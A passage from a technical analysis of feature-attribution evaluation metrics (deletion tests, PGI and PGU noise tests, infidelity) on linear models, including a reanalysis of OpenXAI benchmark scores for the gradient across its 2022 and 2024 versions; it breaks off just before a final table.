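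These conditions are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey list a vector of zeros, the population mean and a sample from the training data among the usual baselines. Standardised features have a mean of zero, so a baseline of zero is their mean. A randomly chosen row of the data also gives an average contribution of zero if it comes from the same population as the test inputs. Replacing a feature with random noise has the same average effect on a linear model as replacing it with the mean of the noise.

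Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) ran a test of this kind in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by two versions of the Shapley value, and reset up to ten features to their means in that order. They measured the change in the predicted log odds of default, which are linear in the features. Ranking by the first version, which for a linear model equals wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), lowered the log odds far more than ranking by the second, which spreads credit among correlated features. Resetting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), so no ranking could have beaten the first version for any applicant, provided that they sorted by the signed values.

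Chen and colleagues write that this version first changes the feature with the largest absolute value of wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). That would be a bad choice when the contribution is negative, because resetting the feature would raise the risk of default. They did not test the coefficients. If they had, the average change in log odds over all applicants would have been zero at every step, as long as the means came from the same applicants. The SHAP software library includes a method that returns a model's coefficients as attributions, which its developers offer "only for benchmark comparisons". In a test like this one, that method would score the same on average as a random ordering.

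The gradient can score much better or much worse than random on a single input, so a real benchmark will show a small gap between their averages. If the features in the four-feature model are independent and standard normal, the difference between the signed gradient's score and the random average has a standard deviation of about 5.4 across inputs. Averaged over 1,000 inputs, the gap is typically about 0.17, while the contribution order beats random by 6.1 on average in the same setting.

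The gradient of a linear model predicts the effect of any change exactly, so someone who knows w, x and r can calculate every point on a deletion curve before the test begins. The gradient still ties with random because the tester uses it only to sort the features, without multiplying each coefficient by the distance the feature will move. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat attribution methods as linear approximations to a model, each fitted to its own kind of perturbation. The gradient corresponds to very small additive noise, and occlusion to switching single features off. They prove that no explanation can approximate a nonlinear model well under every kind of perturbation, but they exempt linear models, for which one explanation can be right under all of them.

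### When the tie breaks

If the baseline differs from the mean, feature i has an average contribution of wᵢ(μᵢ − rᵢ), and the best fixed order sorts the features by this quantity. The signed gradient gives this order when every feature's mean lies the same distance above its baseline. This roughly holds for pixel brightness with a black baseline, if all parts of the images are about equally bright on average. A baseline taken from the training data can also differ slightly from the test data's mean, which gives fixed orders a small advantage or disadvantage.

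Scoring a probability instead of the log odds can break the tie too, because the sigmoid is curved. Suppose the features are independent and normal, and the baseline is their means. If the predicted probability at the baseline is ½, the average probability stays at ½ at every step for any fixed order. If it is above ½, variation in the log odds pulls the average probability down towards ½, so removing the features that cause the most variation first raises the average sooner. With standardised features, those are the features with the largest coefficients, so the gradient's magnitude order does worse than random. If the probability at the baseline is below ½, the magnitude order does better than random.

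Scoring the predicted class makes a larger change. Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability of whichever class the model predicted, so the scored output varies from input to input. For a linear model with two classes and no constant, let z = w·x and suppose the model predicts the positive class when z is above zero. The score for the predicted class is z for positive predictions and −z for negative ones, which is |z| in both cases. Feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ to this score when z is positive and −wᵢxᵢ when z is negative.

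Suppose again that the features are independent and standard normal with a baseline of 0, and write ‖w‖ for √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). Among inputs with a given z, the average of xᵢ is wᵢz/‖w‖². The average contribution to the predicted class is therefore wᵢ²/‖w‖² times the average of |z|. Since z is normal with standard deviation ‖w‖, the average of |z| is √(2/π)·‖w‖, which gives

average contribution of feature i = √(2/π)·wᵢ²/‖w‖

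This is never negative, and it is larger for features whose coefficients have larger magnitude. A feature with a large coefficient often determines which class the model predicts, so it tends to have pushed the score towards that class. Ranking features by gradient magnitude now gives the best fixed order, and it beats a random order unless all the coefficients have the same magnitude.

The table gives average deletion scores for the coefficients 3, −2, 1 and −0.5 under these assumptions.

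| Order | One fixed output | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, signed | −6.07 | −1.56 |
| Gradient, magnitude | 0 | 1.43 |
| Random | 0 | 4.52 |
| Gradient, signed | 0 | 4.52 |

The magnitude order gains about half as much over random as the contribution order does, and the signed order gains nothing. The signed order's entry in the last column assumes that the tester takes the gradient of the predicted class's score. This gradient is w for positive predictions and −w for negative ones, so the signed order for negative predictions is the reverse of the order for positive ones. The average contributions are the same in both classes, so the signed order's gain in one class cancels its loss in the other.

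If the tester instead uses w for both classes, the signed order scores 2.85 with these coefficients and beats random, because the largest coefficient is positive. It ties again when the positive and negative coefficients balance. With coefficients 3, 1, −1 and −3, the average score for the predicted class starts at 3.57. The signed order lowers it to 1.96, 1.78, 1.61 and 0, and a random order lowers it to 2.68, 1.78, 0.89 and 0. Each set of four scores adds up to 5.35. The signed order removes one of the two important features first and the other last, so it is ahead of random after the first step and equally far behind after the third. A test that stopped early, like the image tests of Samek and colleagues, would score the signed gradient better than random.

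The advantage of the magnitude order also shrinks when one class dominates. Adding a constant b to the model multiplies the average contributions by exp(−b²/(2‖w‖²)). When b is twice ‖w‖, this factor is 0.14 and the model assigns about 98% of inputs to the same class. Scoring the predicted class is then almost the same as scoring one fixed output, and the gradient again scores close to random.

### Similar coefficients and unscaled features

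Coefficients of similar size have the same effect. The magnitude order's average score for the predicted class is 53% below random with coefficients 3, 1, −1 and −3, but only 6% below with 1.1, 1, −1 and −1.1. If all the coefficients are equal in size, every fixed order ties with random, because all the average contributions are equal.

The contributions still differ from input to input. For two features with coefficients of 1, the gradient and a random order both average 0.56, while the contribution order averages 0. In such a case, a near-random score for the gradient shows only that no fixed order can separate the features, not whether they matter.

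When features are unscaled, ordering them by gradient magnitude can do worse than a random order. If feature i has a standard deviation of sᵢ, its average contribution to the predicted class is proportional to (wᵢsᵢ)², but the gradient order depends only on the size of wᵢ. For example, a credit model might have two independent, normally distributed features: a debt ratio with a coefficient of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and an account balance in dollars with a coefficient of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 100. A typical change in the ratio moves the output by 0.2, while one in the balance moves it by 1. The gradient order puts the ratio first and averages 0.78, compared with 0.41 for a random order and 0.03 for the order that starts with the balance.

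Standardising the features fixes this, but it uses a typical distance for each feature in place of its actual distance from the baseline. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* makes a similar point about its own gradient scores. The paper scaled its gradients by each input's standard deviation and could instead have scaled every variable to the range from 0 to 1, but neither choice accounts for the particular input and baseline being compared.

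## Adding noise to inputs: when the ranking reverses

The deletion metric moves each feature by its own distance from the baseline, so a feature far from its baseline counts for more. Noise of one fixed width moves every feature by a similar amount, whatever its current value. On a linear model, the coefficients alone then determine which order of features is best.

### PGI and PGU

Take an explanation's K highest-ranked features and write the two metrics as

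PGI(K) = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise on the top K features)|

PGU(K) = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise on all the other features)|

where the averages run over random draws of the noise. The area under the curve that Agarwal and colleagues report is in effect an average over every K from 1 to the number of features n.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used an earlier version of PGU in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* to test whether explanations were less accurate for some groups of people than for others. They needed a measure that also worked on neural networks, so they added Gaussian noise to every feature outside the top K and averaged the absolute change in the predicted probability. Their definition takes the K "largest elements" of the explanation, which, read literally, means ranking features by signed value.

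OpenXAI scales features to run from 0 to 1 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical disturbance is about a tenth of a feature's range. It makes 100 draws per input. Binary features can't take Gaussian noise, so the code flips each one with probability 0.1·√(2/π), about 8%, which gives it the same average absolute change as a continuous feature.

### The score on a linear model

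Suppose the tester adds independent Gaussian noise εᵢ with mean 0 and standard deviation s to the features in a set S. The output of a linear model changes by

f(x + ε) − f(x) = Σ wᵢεᵢ, summed over the features in S

A sum of independent Gaussian terms is itself Gaussian, and the variances add, so this change has mean 0 and variance s²·Σwᵢ². The average absolute value of a Gaussian with mean 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives

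average absolute change = s·√(2/π)·√(Σ wᵢ²), summed over the features in S

The score no longer depends on the input x. For each K, it is highest when S contains the K features whose coefficients are largest in magnitude. Ranking features by gradient magnitude selects exactly those features at every K, so the gradient gets the best possible PGI on every input. It also gets the best possible PGU, because it ranks the features with the smallest coefficients last. Non-Gaussian noise favors the same order if it is independent and has the same symmetric distribution for every feature.

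Averaging over inputs produced a tie for the deletion metric, but it cannot do so here because the gradient's score is the same at every input, so nothing cancels. The gradient ties exactly with random only if all the coefficients have the same magnitude. Too few draws cannot produce a tie either, because with 100 draws the estimate for one input and one K has a standard error of about 8%, and averaging over 1,000 inputs reduces that to about 0.2%.

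For a linear model, the squares of PGI(K) and PGU(K) always add up to (2/π)·s²·‖w‖², so at any single K, a feature order that does better on one metric also does better on the other. The two metrics can still rank orders differently when averaged over K.

### The four-feature example under noise

The table applies the formula to f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5x₄ with s = 1. The input is again (0.1, −2, 3, 1), which affects only the order of the contributions. Higher PGI and lower PGU are better.

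| Order | Features in order | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | PGI, sum | PGU, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, magnitude | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.39 | 2.88 | 2.99 | 3.01 | 11.27 | 3.12 |
| Gradient, signed | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2.39 | 2.52 | 2.55 | 3.01 | 10.48 | 5.07 |
| Contribution, signed | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 2.99 | 3.01 | 9.38 | 5.38 |
| Random, average | all 24 orders | 1.30 | 2.02 | 2.57 | 3.01 | 8.90 | 5.89 |
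| Contribution, magnitude | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 3.01 | 8.22 | 7.37 |

Under deletion, ranking features by the magnitude of their contributions was close to the best possible, and ranking them by the signed gradient was worse than random. With noise, ranking by contribution magnitude is worse than random, and both gradient rankings are better. Feature 1 causes most of the reversal. Resetting it barely changes the output, but adding noise of width 1 to it has a large effect because its coefficient is 3.

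The signed order of the contributions, which scored best under deletion, stays slightly above random. It happens to put feature 1 third instead of last.

Contributions score worse on this input than on most. For two independent standard normal features, ranking by contribution magnitude puts the feature with the larger coefficient first on a fraction (2/π)·arctan(r) of inputs, where r is the ratio of the larger coefficient to the smaller. With coefficients of 3 and 1, this is 80%, compared with 50% for a random order. On standardised features of this kind, contributions should therefore score between random and the gradient on average, though they can score below random on a particular input.

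The signed gradient's score depends on which outcome is explained, which the table does not show. If the same model is explained in terms of the opposite outcome, such as repaying a loan instead of defaulting on it, every coefficient changes sign. The signed order becomes 2, 4, 3, 1, which puts the most influential feature last. The signed order's PGI drops from 10.48 to 8.08, below the random average, although the model's behavior has not changed. The magnitude order still scores 11.27. A tester who follows the definition by Dai and colleagues exactly can therefore get a worse-than-random score for a correct gradient.

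### The width of the noise

If feature i gets noise of its own width sᵢ, the formula becomes √(2/π)·√(Σ sᵢ²wᵢ²), and the best order sorts features by sᵢ|wᵢ|. The choice of widths therefore determines which explanation scores best. With equal widths, it is the gradient. With widths proportional to each feature's standard deviation, it is the gradient of the standardised model. If the width is the feature's distance from its baseline, |xᵢ − rᵢ|, then sᵢ|wᵢ| is the magnitude of the feature's contribution, so the contributions score best.

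Equal widths make sense only if the features share a scale. In the earlier credit model, noise of width 1 on both features would shift the debt ratio by ten standard deviations and the account balance by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The gradient ranks the ratio first, so it would get the best possible PGI, even though it did worse than random under deletion. Contribution magnitude would rank the ratio first on only 13% of inputs and would score below random. Scaling every feature to the range from 0 to 1, as OpenXAI does, removes the worst distortions. But if a feature has a few extreme values, most of its scaled data lies in a small part of that range, so the noise is still large compared with its usual variation.

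In Han and colleagues' analysis, some methods return contributions rather than w because they multiply the features by random factors and fit their weights to those factors. On a linear model, fitting the weights to the altered feature values would give w instead.

### Absolute changes and signed changes

Han and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test. They explained 100 test inputs for each model, took the top K features of each explanation, and either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise. They recorded the absolute change in the prediction and repeated both tests on the bottom K features. On a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy, the best methods when features were set to zero were LIME, a Shapley estimator, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. With noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were best. Han and colleagues report consistent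 results for their other models, including a linear and a logistic regression.

They use this to illustrate their theorem that no explanation can suit every kind of perturbation, but the theorem does not cover the linear regression. In that case, the best-scoring explanation changes only because the test uses only the order of the features.

Their zeroing test differs from the deletion metric in a way that matters for the gradient. For a linear model with independent standard normal features and a baseline of 0, resetting the features in S changes the output by Σwᵢxᵢ. This change has the same distribution over inputs as Σwᵢεᵢ has over noise draws with s = 1, so any fixed order gives the same average absolute change as in the noise test. Ordering features by gradient magnitude scores 11.27, and a random order scores 8.90.

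So the gradient ties with random under deletion only when rises and falls are allowed to cancel in the average. If absolute changes are averaged instead, the gradient beats random even with a mean baseline. Ranking features by the magnitude of their contributions does better still, because it picks out the largest terms for each input separately.

### Proposition 3.2 and the direction of the noise

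Picard and colleagues analyse a noise test without absolute values. In their Proposition 3.2, the tester adds noise drawn uniformly from [0, 1] to the features one after another and sums the outputs as in the deletion metric, where a lower score is better. They conclude that saliency (their name for the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad are optimal, as is every attribution that ranks features by signed coefficient.

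This noise has a mean of ½, so on average it raises every feature by half a unit. After k steps the average output is f(x) plus half the sum of the first k coefficients. Adding up the steps gives

average score = n·f(x) + ½·(n·w₍₁₎ + (n − 1)·w₍₂₎ + … + 1·w₍ₙ₎)

where w₍ₖ₎ is the coefficient of the feature that the tester disturbs at step k. Raising a feature with a positive coefficient raises the output. Starting with the largest coefficients therefore makes the score as high as possible, which is the worst result on a metric where lower is better. The best order starts with the most negative coefficient.

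| Order | Features in order | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse of signed gradient | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 24.95 |
| Contribution, signed | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 27.45 |
| Random, average | all 24 orders | 29.08 |
| Gradient, magnitude | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 30.95 |
| Gradient, signed | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 33.20 |

The error is in the last step of the proof. Picard and colleagues correctly set out to minimise the weighted sum, but then apply the rearrangement inequality in the wrong direction and get the order that maximises it. The same mistake did not affect the result of Proposition 3.1, because they had also dropped a minus sign in that proof and the two errors cancelled. Here the noise is added to the features, so there is no minus sign to drop. Their corollary for insertion has the same problem. The average output stays highest when the features with the largest coefficients keep their positive noise longest,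 so these features should again come last.

The proposition becomes correct if the tester subtracts the noise, or if the metric gives a better score when the output rises. Its broader lesson still holds, because the best order under this noise depends on the coefficients, not on the contributions.

With zero-mean noise, the average output stays at f(x) whichever features the tester disturbs, so every explanation ties with random on the signed version of the test. PGI avoids this by taking the absolute value of the change in output before averaging.

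### A noise test that keeps the numbers

All these tests turn an explanation into an order and discard its values. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that keeps them. The tester subtracts a random change I from the input, uses the attribution a to predict how far the output falls, and squares the error:

infidelity = average of (I·a − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

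For a linear model, f(x) − f(x − I) = w·I, so infidelity is the average of (I·(a − w))². This is zero for the gradient, a = w, whatever the distribution of I. The gradient therefore gets the best possible score both when I is noise and when I resets features to a baseline, so the reversal between deletion and noise disappears.

On nonlinear models, the best explanation depends on the perturbation. Yeh and colleagues prove that when single features are changed by tiny amounts, the best explanation is the gradient. When single features are set to zero, it is a set of scores that give occlusion when multiplied by the input. On a linear model, the gradient and these scores both equal w for every nonzero feature.

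The perturbations have to vary enough to test each coefficient. If the only perturbation is the change from x to the baseline, the attribution has to predict only one number, which is 6.8 in the four-feature example. Assigning 68 to feature 1 and zero to the other features predicts it perfectly, because 68 × 0.1 = 6.8.

Contributions need an adjustment before this test. They are in units of the output, so multiplying them by a change in the input counts the distance twice. Without the adjustment, the contributions in the example have an infidelity of 47.3 under noise of width 1, although they are exact. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of explanation separately.

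### The average over K

Summing PGI over all K can make the gradient's lead look small. When K equals n, the noise covers every feature, so all explanations get the same score. In the example, this shared term adds 3.01 to each total. Ranking features by gradient magnitude scores 85% above random at K = 1, but 27% above random in the sum over all K.

The best explanation of a linear output always scores less than twice as much as a random order. No set of features can score more than s·√(2/π)·‖w‖, the score for all n features together. A random set of K features scores on average at least K/n of that maximum, since √(Σwᵢ²) over the set is never less than Σwᵢ² divided by ‖w‖. Averaged over K from 1 to n, a random order therefore gets at least (n + 1)/(2n) of the maximum, so the best explanation can score at most 2n/(n + 1) times as much. With 20 features this limit is about 1.9, and it is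 reached only if a single feature has a non-zero coefficient.

Differences are larger at small K, up to a factor of n at K = 1. For PGU, noise on features with zero coefficients doesn't change the model's output, so a good explanation can score zero and the factor has no upper limit.

### Saturated probabilities

OpenXAI scores the change in the model's predicted probability. For small noise, this is about the change in the logit (the sum inside the sigmoid) times the sigmoid's slope. The slope is 0.25 at a logit of 0, where the probability is ½. At a logit of 4, where the probability is 0.982, the slope is about 0.018, so the same noise changes the probability by about a fourteenth as much.

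In the example, with noise of width 0.1, the logit change averaged over K is 0.28 when features are ordered by gradient magnitude and 0.22 when they are ordered at random. Multiplying by the sigmoid's slope converts these to probability changes of 0.070 and 0.056 for an input with a logit of 0, and 0.005 and 0.004 for one with a logit of 4. At the example's own logit of 6.8, both round to 0.000.

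Saturation of this kind shrinks the gradient's score and the random score by the same factor, so the gradient still beats random by the same ratio. The difference can disappear when the scores are rounded, especially if the model is confident about most inputs.

Strong noise reduces the proportional lead. If the coefficients are so large that the noise usually pushes the logit far into one of the sigmoid's flat ends, the probability moves to nearly 0 or nearly 1 with about equal chance, so the average absolute change is close to ½ for any starting point. Once a set contains one feature with a large enough coefficient, adding others makes almost no difference, and it no longer matters which influential feature comes first.

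### Scoring the predicted class

Some tests score the predicted class instead of its probability. The class does not change until the logit crosses zero. In the example, the logit is 6.8, and noise of width 0.1 on all four features gives it a standard deviation of 0.38, so the boundary is 18 standard deviations away and every explanation scores zero. With the same noise at width 1, the class changes in about 3.6% of draws. Ranking features by gradient magnitude is still best in theory, but a test with 100 draws would have only about four changes to compare.

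Rawal and colleagues, who also argue that PGI favors gradient-like methods, built an example in which PGI fails because the model outputs hard labels. The model has two features and outputs 1 if the first is positive and 0 otherwise. At the point (2, 2), an explanation that ranks the first feature higher is clearly right and one that ranks the second higher is clearly wrong. Both get a PGI of zero until the noise is wide enough to push the first feature below zero. By then, many of the perturbed points lie far from the data, where the model's outputs may mean little. Any test that needs wide noise has this problem with distant points, but the zero scores at smaller widths come from the 0-or-1 output. With a logistic regression on the first feature, scored by probability, the right explanation would have a positive PGI at any noise width and the wrong one would have zero.

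Hard labels have the same effect when the tester removes features. *Fairness and Explainability* (2022) describes two versions of a removal test, one based on the predicted probability and one on whether the predicted label is correct. It uses the label version for stability and masks only the most important feature. In the four-feature example, resetting any one feature to its baseline leaves the logit at 2.8 or higher. The predicted class stays the same, so the gradient, the contributions and a random attribution all score zero.

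## The OpenXAI benchmark: two sets of results for the same gradient

On a linear model, a perturbation test that uses noise of equal width should score the gradient higher than any other explanation. OpenXAI applies this kind of test to logistic regression, but the scores that Agarwal and colleagues published in June 2022 contradict the prediction. The gradient roughly tied with random numbers on one dataset and lost to them on another. In March 2024 they published new scores, in which the gradient clearly beats random numbers on both. They don't discuss the difference. Judging from the numbers, the 2022 code most likely sorted features by signed value when it should have used magnitude.

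### Datasets, models and agreement metrics

The benchmark has seven real datasets and one synthetic one. Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. The logistic regression is 72% accurate on HELOC, where the task is to predict whether a homeowner will repay a line of credit within two years, and 83% accurate on Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For the 2024 scores, the researchers explained the first 1,000 test inputs of each dataset with the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, gradient times input, SHAP and LIME. As a control, they also scored random importance numbers.

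Besides PGI and PGU, the benchmark has six metrics that compare an explanation with the coefficients of the logistic regression. Three of them matter here:

- Feature agreement is the share of the explanation's top K features that are also among the top K by coefficient.
- Sign agreement counts such a feature only if it has the same sign in both lists.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all feature pairs that the explanation and the coefficients put in the same order. If the coefficients rank three features 1, 2, 3 and the explanation ranks them 1, 3, 2, they agree on two pairs out of three. Random numbers agree on half of the pairs on average.

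The synthetic dataset has a known rule that differs between ten clusters of points, but the reference for logistic regression is still the list of coefficients. This makes sense because a model with one coefficient per feature can't follow ten different rules. Logistic regression's accuracy on this dataset is 82%, compared with 90% for the neural network.

### The scores

The table gives PGI first (higher is better) and PGU second (lower is better), all for logistic regression.

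| Explanation | HELOC, 2022 | HELOC, 2024 | Adult, 2022 | Adult, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.130 / 0.123 | 0.039 / 0.098 | 0.326 / 0.282 | 0.043 / 0.130 |
| Gradient | 0.131 / 0.129 | 0.076 / 0.073 | 0.297 / 0.391 | 0.124 / 0.065 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.177 / 0.054 | 0.076 / 0.073 | 0.485 / 0.082 | 0.124 / 0.065 |
| LIME | 0.104 / 0.156 | 0.076 / 0.073 | 0.420 / 0.269 | 0.126 / 0.063 |
| Gradient times input | 0.135 / 0.123 | 0.046 / 0.096 | 0.395 / 0.193 | 0.062 / 0.124 |
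| SHAP | 0.136 / 0.121 | 0.045 / 0.096 | 0.391 / 0.205 | 0.062 / 0.125 |

In both years the gradient's pairwise rank agreement with the coefficients was 1.000. In 2022, though, its PGI on HELOC was only 0.001 above random and its PGU was slightly worse than random. On Adult it was worse than random on both metrics. Gradient times input and SHAP scored better than the gradient on both datasets, so anyone choosing a method by the 2022 scores would have preferred them, whereas anyone using the 2024 scores would have chosen the gradient.

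The 2022 scores also conflict with the definition of the metric. In a logistic regression, SmoothGrad averages positive multiples of the same coefficients, so it ranks features by magnitude in the same order as the gradient. The two methods should therefore have the same PGI, apart from sampling error, but SmoothGrad scored 0.177 against the gradient's 0.131 on HELOC and 0.485 against 0.297 on Adult. Their 2024 scores are equal.

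### Signed order in 2022

The gap makes sense if the code picked the top K features by signed value and SmoothGrad returned magnitudes. Magnitudes are never negative, so sorting them by signed value ranks the features by magnitude, which is the best order. Sorting signed coefficients the same way puts large negative coefficients last.

The software makes this plausible. Agarwal and colleagues built both methods on the Captum library's Saliency class, which returns absolute values by default. Their settings turn absolute values off for the gradient, but they list no such option for SmoothGrad.

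The sign-agreement scores fit too. The gradient scored 0.469 on HELOC and 0.138 on Adult, while SmoothGrad scored 0.274 and 0.741. If both had returned signed coefficients for the same class, their scores would have been equal on each dataset. If SmoothGrad returned only positive numbers, its sign agreement measures how many of the top-ranked features have positive coefficients. Dividing it by the feature agreement (0.957 on HELOC and 0.923 on Adult) puts that share at about 29% on HELOC and 80% on Adult.

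The gradient's own low sign agreement probably has a different cause. If the code explained whichever class the model predicted, all the signs would flip together whenever the prediction changed. In that case, dividing sign agreement by feature agreement gives the share of inputs for which the gradient had the same signs as the coefficients. On OpenXAI's leaderboard, which still shows the 2022 scores, this share is 49% for both HELOC and the synthetic data, the two datasets with balanced classes. For the unbalanced datasets, it is 15% for Adult, 89% for German Credit, 92% for COMPAS (criminal reoffending) and 98% for Give Me Some Credit (financial distress).

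Flipped signs did not lower the gradient's scores on the agreement metrics that ignore sign. The gradient had the highest possible rank agreement on HELOC, which would be impossible if those metrics had ranked features by signed value, because that order was reversed for half of the inputs. So the benchmark seems to have ranked features by magnitude when it compared explanations with the coefficients, and by signed value when it added noise to the features.

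### Predicting the gradient's score from LIME's

LIME's results allow a stricter test. LIME's sign agreement on HELOC in 2022 was 0.929, close to the maximum of 0.957, so it returned nearly the same signed coefficients for every input. If the code sorted by signed value, LIME's score is roughly what we would get by ranking the features by their signed coefficients in w. The gradient would have ranked them in this order for some inputs and in the reverse order for the others.

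Reversing an order roughly swaps its PGI and PGU, because the first K features in one order are the last K in the other. The gradient's expected PGI is therefore a weighted average of LIME's PGI and LIME's PGU, where the weight on the PGI is the share of inputs with matching signs. For HELOC this gives

0.49 × 0.104 + 0.51 × 0.156 ≈ 0.131

which is the published score. The same calculation works for PGU and for the other datasets:

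| Dataset | Inputs with matching signs | LIME, PGI / PGU | Gradient, predicted | Gradient, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 49% | 0.104 / 0.156 | 0.131 / 0.129 | 0.131 / 0.129 |
| Adult | 15% | 0.420 / 0.269 | 0.292 / 0.397 | 0.297 / 0.391 |
| Synthetic | 49% | 0.154 / 0.180 | 0.167 / 0.167 | 0.171 / 0.162 |
| COMPAS | 92% | 0.108 / 0.107 | 0.108 / 0.107 | 0.109 / 0.105 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 98% | 0.060 / 0.264 | 0.063 / 0.261 | 0.066 / 0.259 |
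| German Credit | 89% | 0.156 / 0.169 | 0.157 / 0.168 | 0.149 / 0.174 |

The match to three decimals on HELOC is partly luck, because the swap is only approximate. PGI includes the case where every feature gets noise and PGU does not, and LIME only approximates the coefficients. COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit are weak tests because the signs almost always match there, so the gradient and LIME should score about the same anyway. Adult is the most informative case, because the gradient and LIME had almost the same coefficients but PGI scores of 0.297 and 0.420. The flipped signs account for nearly all of that gap.

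German Credit fits worst, probably because it has 60 columns after categories are converted to binary features, while K seems to have run only from 1 to 20. With that range, reversing the order does not swap the two scores.

This is still inference, and only the 2022 code could confirm it. But a signed sort explains the scores of three methods on several datasets, and sampling noise would not produce such regular differences.

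### Why HELOC tied and Adult fell below random

A signed order does not always score the same as a random one. On HELOC, the coefficients' signs matched for about half of the inputs, so the gradient's score is close to the average of the scores for an order and its reverse. Each influential feature is near the top for some inputs and near the bottom for others, much as in a random order.

The signed order is still not quite random, which explains why the gradient's PGI was slightly better than random while its PGU was worse. For example, with coefficients 3, 1, −1 and −3 and noise of width 1, the signed order has one large coefficient at each end, so both the top and the bottom group contain an influential feature until the last step. Summed over K, its PGI is 11.1 and its PGU is 7.6, compared with 10.7 and 7.1 for a random order. A higher score is better for PGI but worse for PGU. The magnitude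 order has a PGI of 12.8 and a PGU of 4.6.

On Adult, about 80% of the top-ranked features had positive coefficients, but the gradient's signs were flipped for 85% of inputs, so the code usually put the most influential features near the bottom of the list. LIME kept the original signs and so scored better than random on both metrics.

Gradient times input also had flipped signs on Adult, but it still scored much better than the gradient. This may be because many features in Adult, such as capital gains, are often zero. When a feature is zero, its contribution is also zero, which puts it in the middle of a list sorted by signed value, while its flipped gradient may put it at the very bottom.

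The gradient did even worse on Give Me Some Credit, where its PGI was 0.066 and SmoothGrad's was 0.277. The leaderboard has no random score, but the bound from the previous section lets us estimate one roughly. With ten features, a random order should get at least 55% of the best possible score on a linear output. The best possible score here is at least SmoothGrad's 0.277, so a random order should get at least 0.15. The gradient scored less than half of that, although its signs were right for 98% of inputs. Correct signs don't prevent a low score when the code sorts by signed value, because the largest coefficients may be negative and would then be ranked last.

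### How many features counted as important

The two versions also seem to differ in the range of K. Agarwal and colleagues define PGI, PGU and the agreement scores as areas under a curve over all values of K. But in the hyperparameter appendix of the 2022 version, the metrics use the top 25% of features. The 2024 appendix allows K to be a whole number, a fraction of the features or all of them, but doesn't state which setting produced the tables.

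The 2022 tables followed the definition and not the 25% rule in the appendix, at least for feature agreement. The scores for random numbers show this, because their expected value depends only on K and the number of features n. A random list of K features shares K/n of its entries with the correct list on average. Averaged over all K, this is about one half, and the published 2022 score on HELOC was 0.498. The gradient's score of 0.957 also fits the definition, since it equals 22/23, which is the area under a flat line at 1 from K = 1 to K = 23, divided by 23.

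In 2024, random feature agreement on HELOC fell to 0.149. A quarter of 23 features, rounded up, is 6, and the average of K/23 for K from 1 to 6 is 0.152. The same rule predicts the other datasets well:

| Dataset | Features | Largest K | Random feature agreement, predicted | Published, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 6 | 0.152 | 0.149 |
| Adult | 13 | 4 | 0.192 | 0.188 |
| Synthetic | 20 | 5 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
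| German Credit | 60 | 15 | 0.133 | 0.129 |
| COMPAS | 7 | 2 | 0.214 | 0.209 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.197 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 15 | 4 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 2 | 0.188 | 0.154 |

Pima is the only dataset with a clear mismatch, and its standard error is 0.02 because the test set is small. So the 2024 scores appear to average over K from 1 to a quarter of the features, although the same paper still defines them over all K.

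PGI seems to follow the same rule. When PGI is averaged over every K on a linear output, the best explanation can score at most twice as much as a random one. In 2024, the gradient's PGI was 2.9 times the random score on Adult and 2.7 times on Give Me Some Credit, which is too high for an average over every K. This limit is only approximate for probabilities, but the sigmoid alone seems unlikely to explain such a large excess.

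The smaller range of K makes the gradient's lead look larger but did not create it. SmoothGrad's results show that the gradient, sorted by magnitude, would have scored 1.36 times the random PGI on HELOC and 1.49 times on Adult in 2022. The sorting error therefore accounts for the tie, and the smaller range of K probably explains most of the further rise to 1.9 and 2.9.

### Other changes between the versions

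The models or the test inputs changed as well. Gradient times input involves no sampling, so its pairwise rank agreement with the coefficients should stay the same for the same model and inputs. But between 2022 and 2024 it fell from 0.641 to 0.599 on HELOC and from 0.580 to 0.538 on Adult.

The width of the noise is less certain. The 2022 appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.05, while the 2024 appendix gives 0.1 for PGI and PGU. Doubling the noise should roughly double the scores, but √(PGI² + PGU²) for the gradient on HELOC fell from 0.184 to 0.105. Either the new model has much smaller coefficients, or the 2022 tests used wider noise than the appendix gives. This doesn't much affect the diagnosis, because every explanation within one table was tested with the same noise, but a PGI of 0.131 in 2022 can't be compared directly with one of 0.076 in 2024.

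Absolute values are off for the gradient in both appendices, and the gradient's sign agreement in 2024 is a perfect 1.000, so its explanations still carry signs. The correction must therefore have come from how the code ranks features, not from a switch to unsigned explanations. LIME's results support this, because its PGI on HELOC rose from below random to almost twice the random score even though it returned signed coefficients in both years.

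### The 2024 scores and the linear analysis

The 2024 scores agree well with the formula for linear models, under which PGI² + PGU² should be the same for every explanation at any single K. On HELOC, the square root of this sum is 0.105 for random numbers and for the gradient, and 0.106 for gradient times input and SHAP, even though the published scores are averages over K and measure probabilities.

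The gradient beats random on both metrics on all eight datasets:

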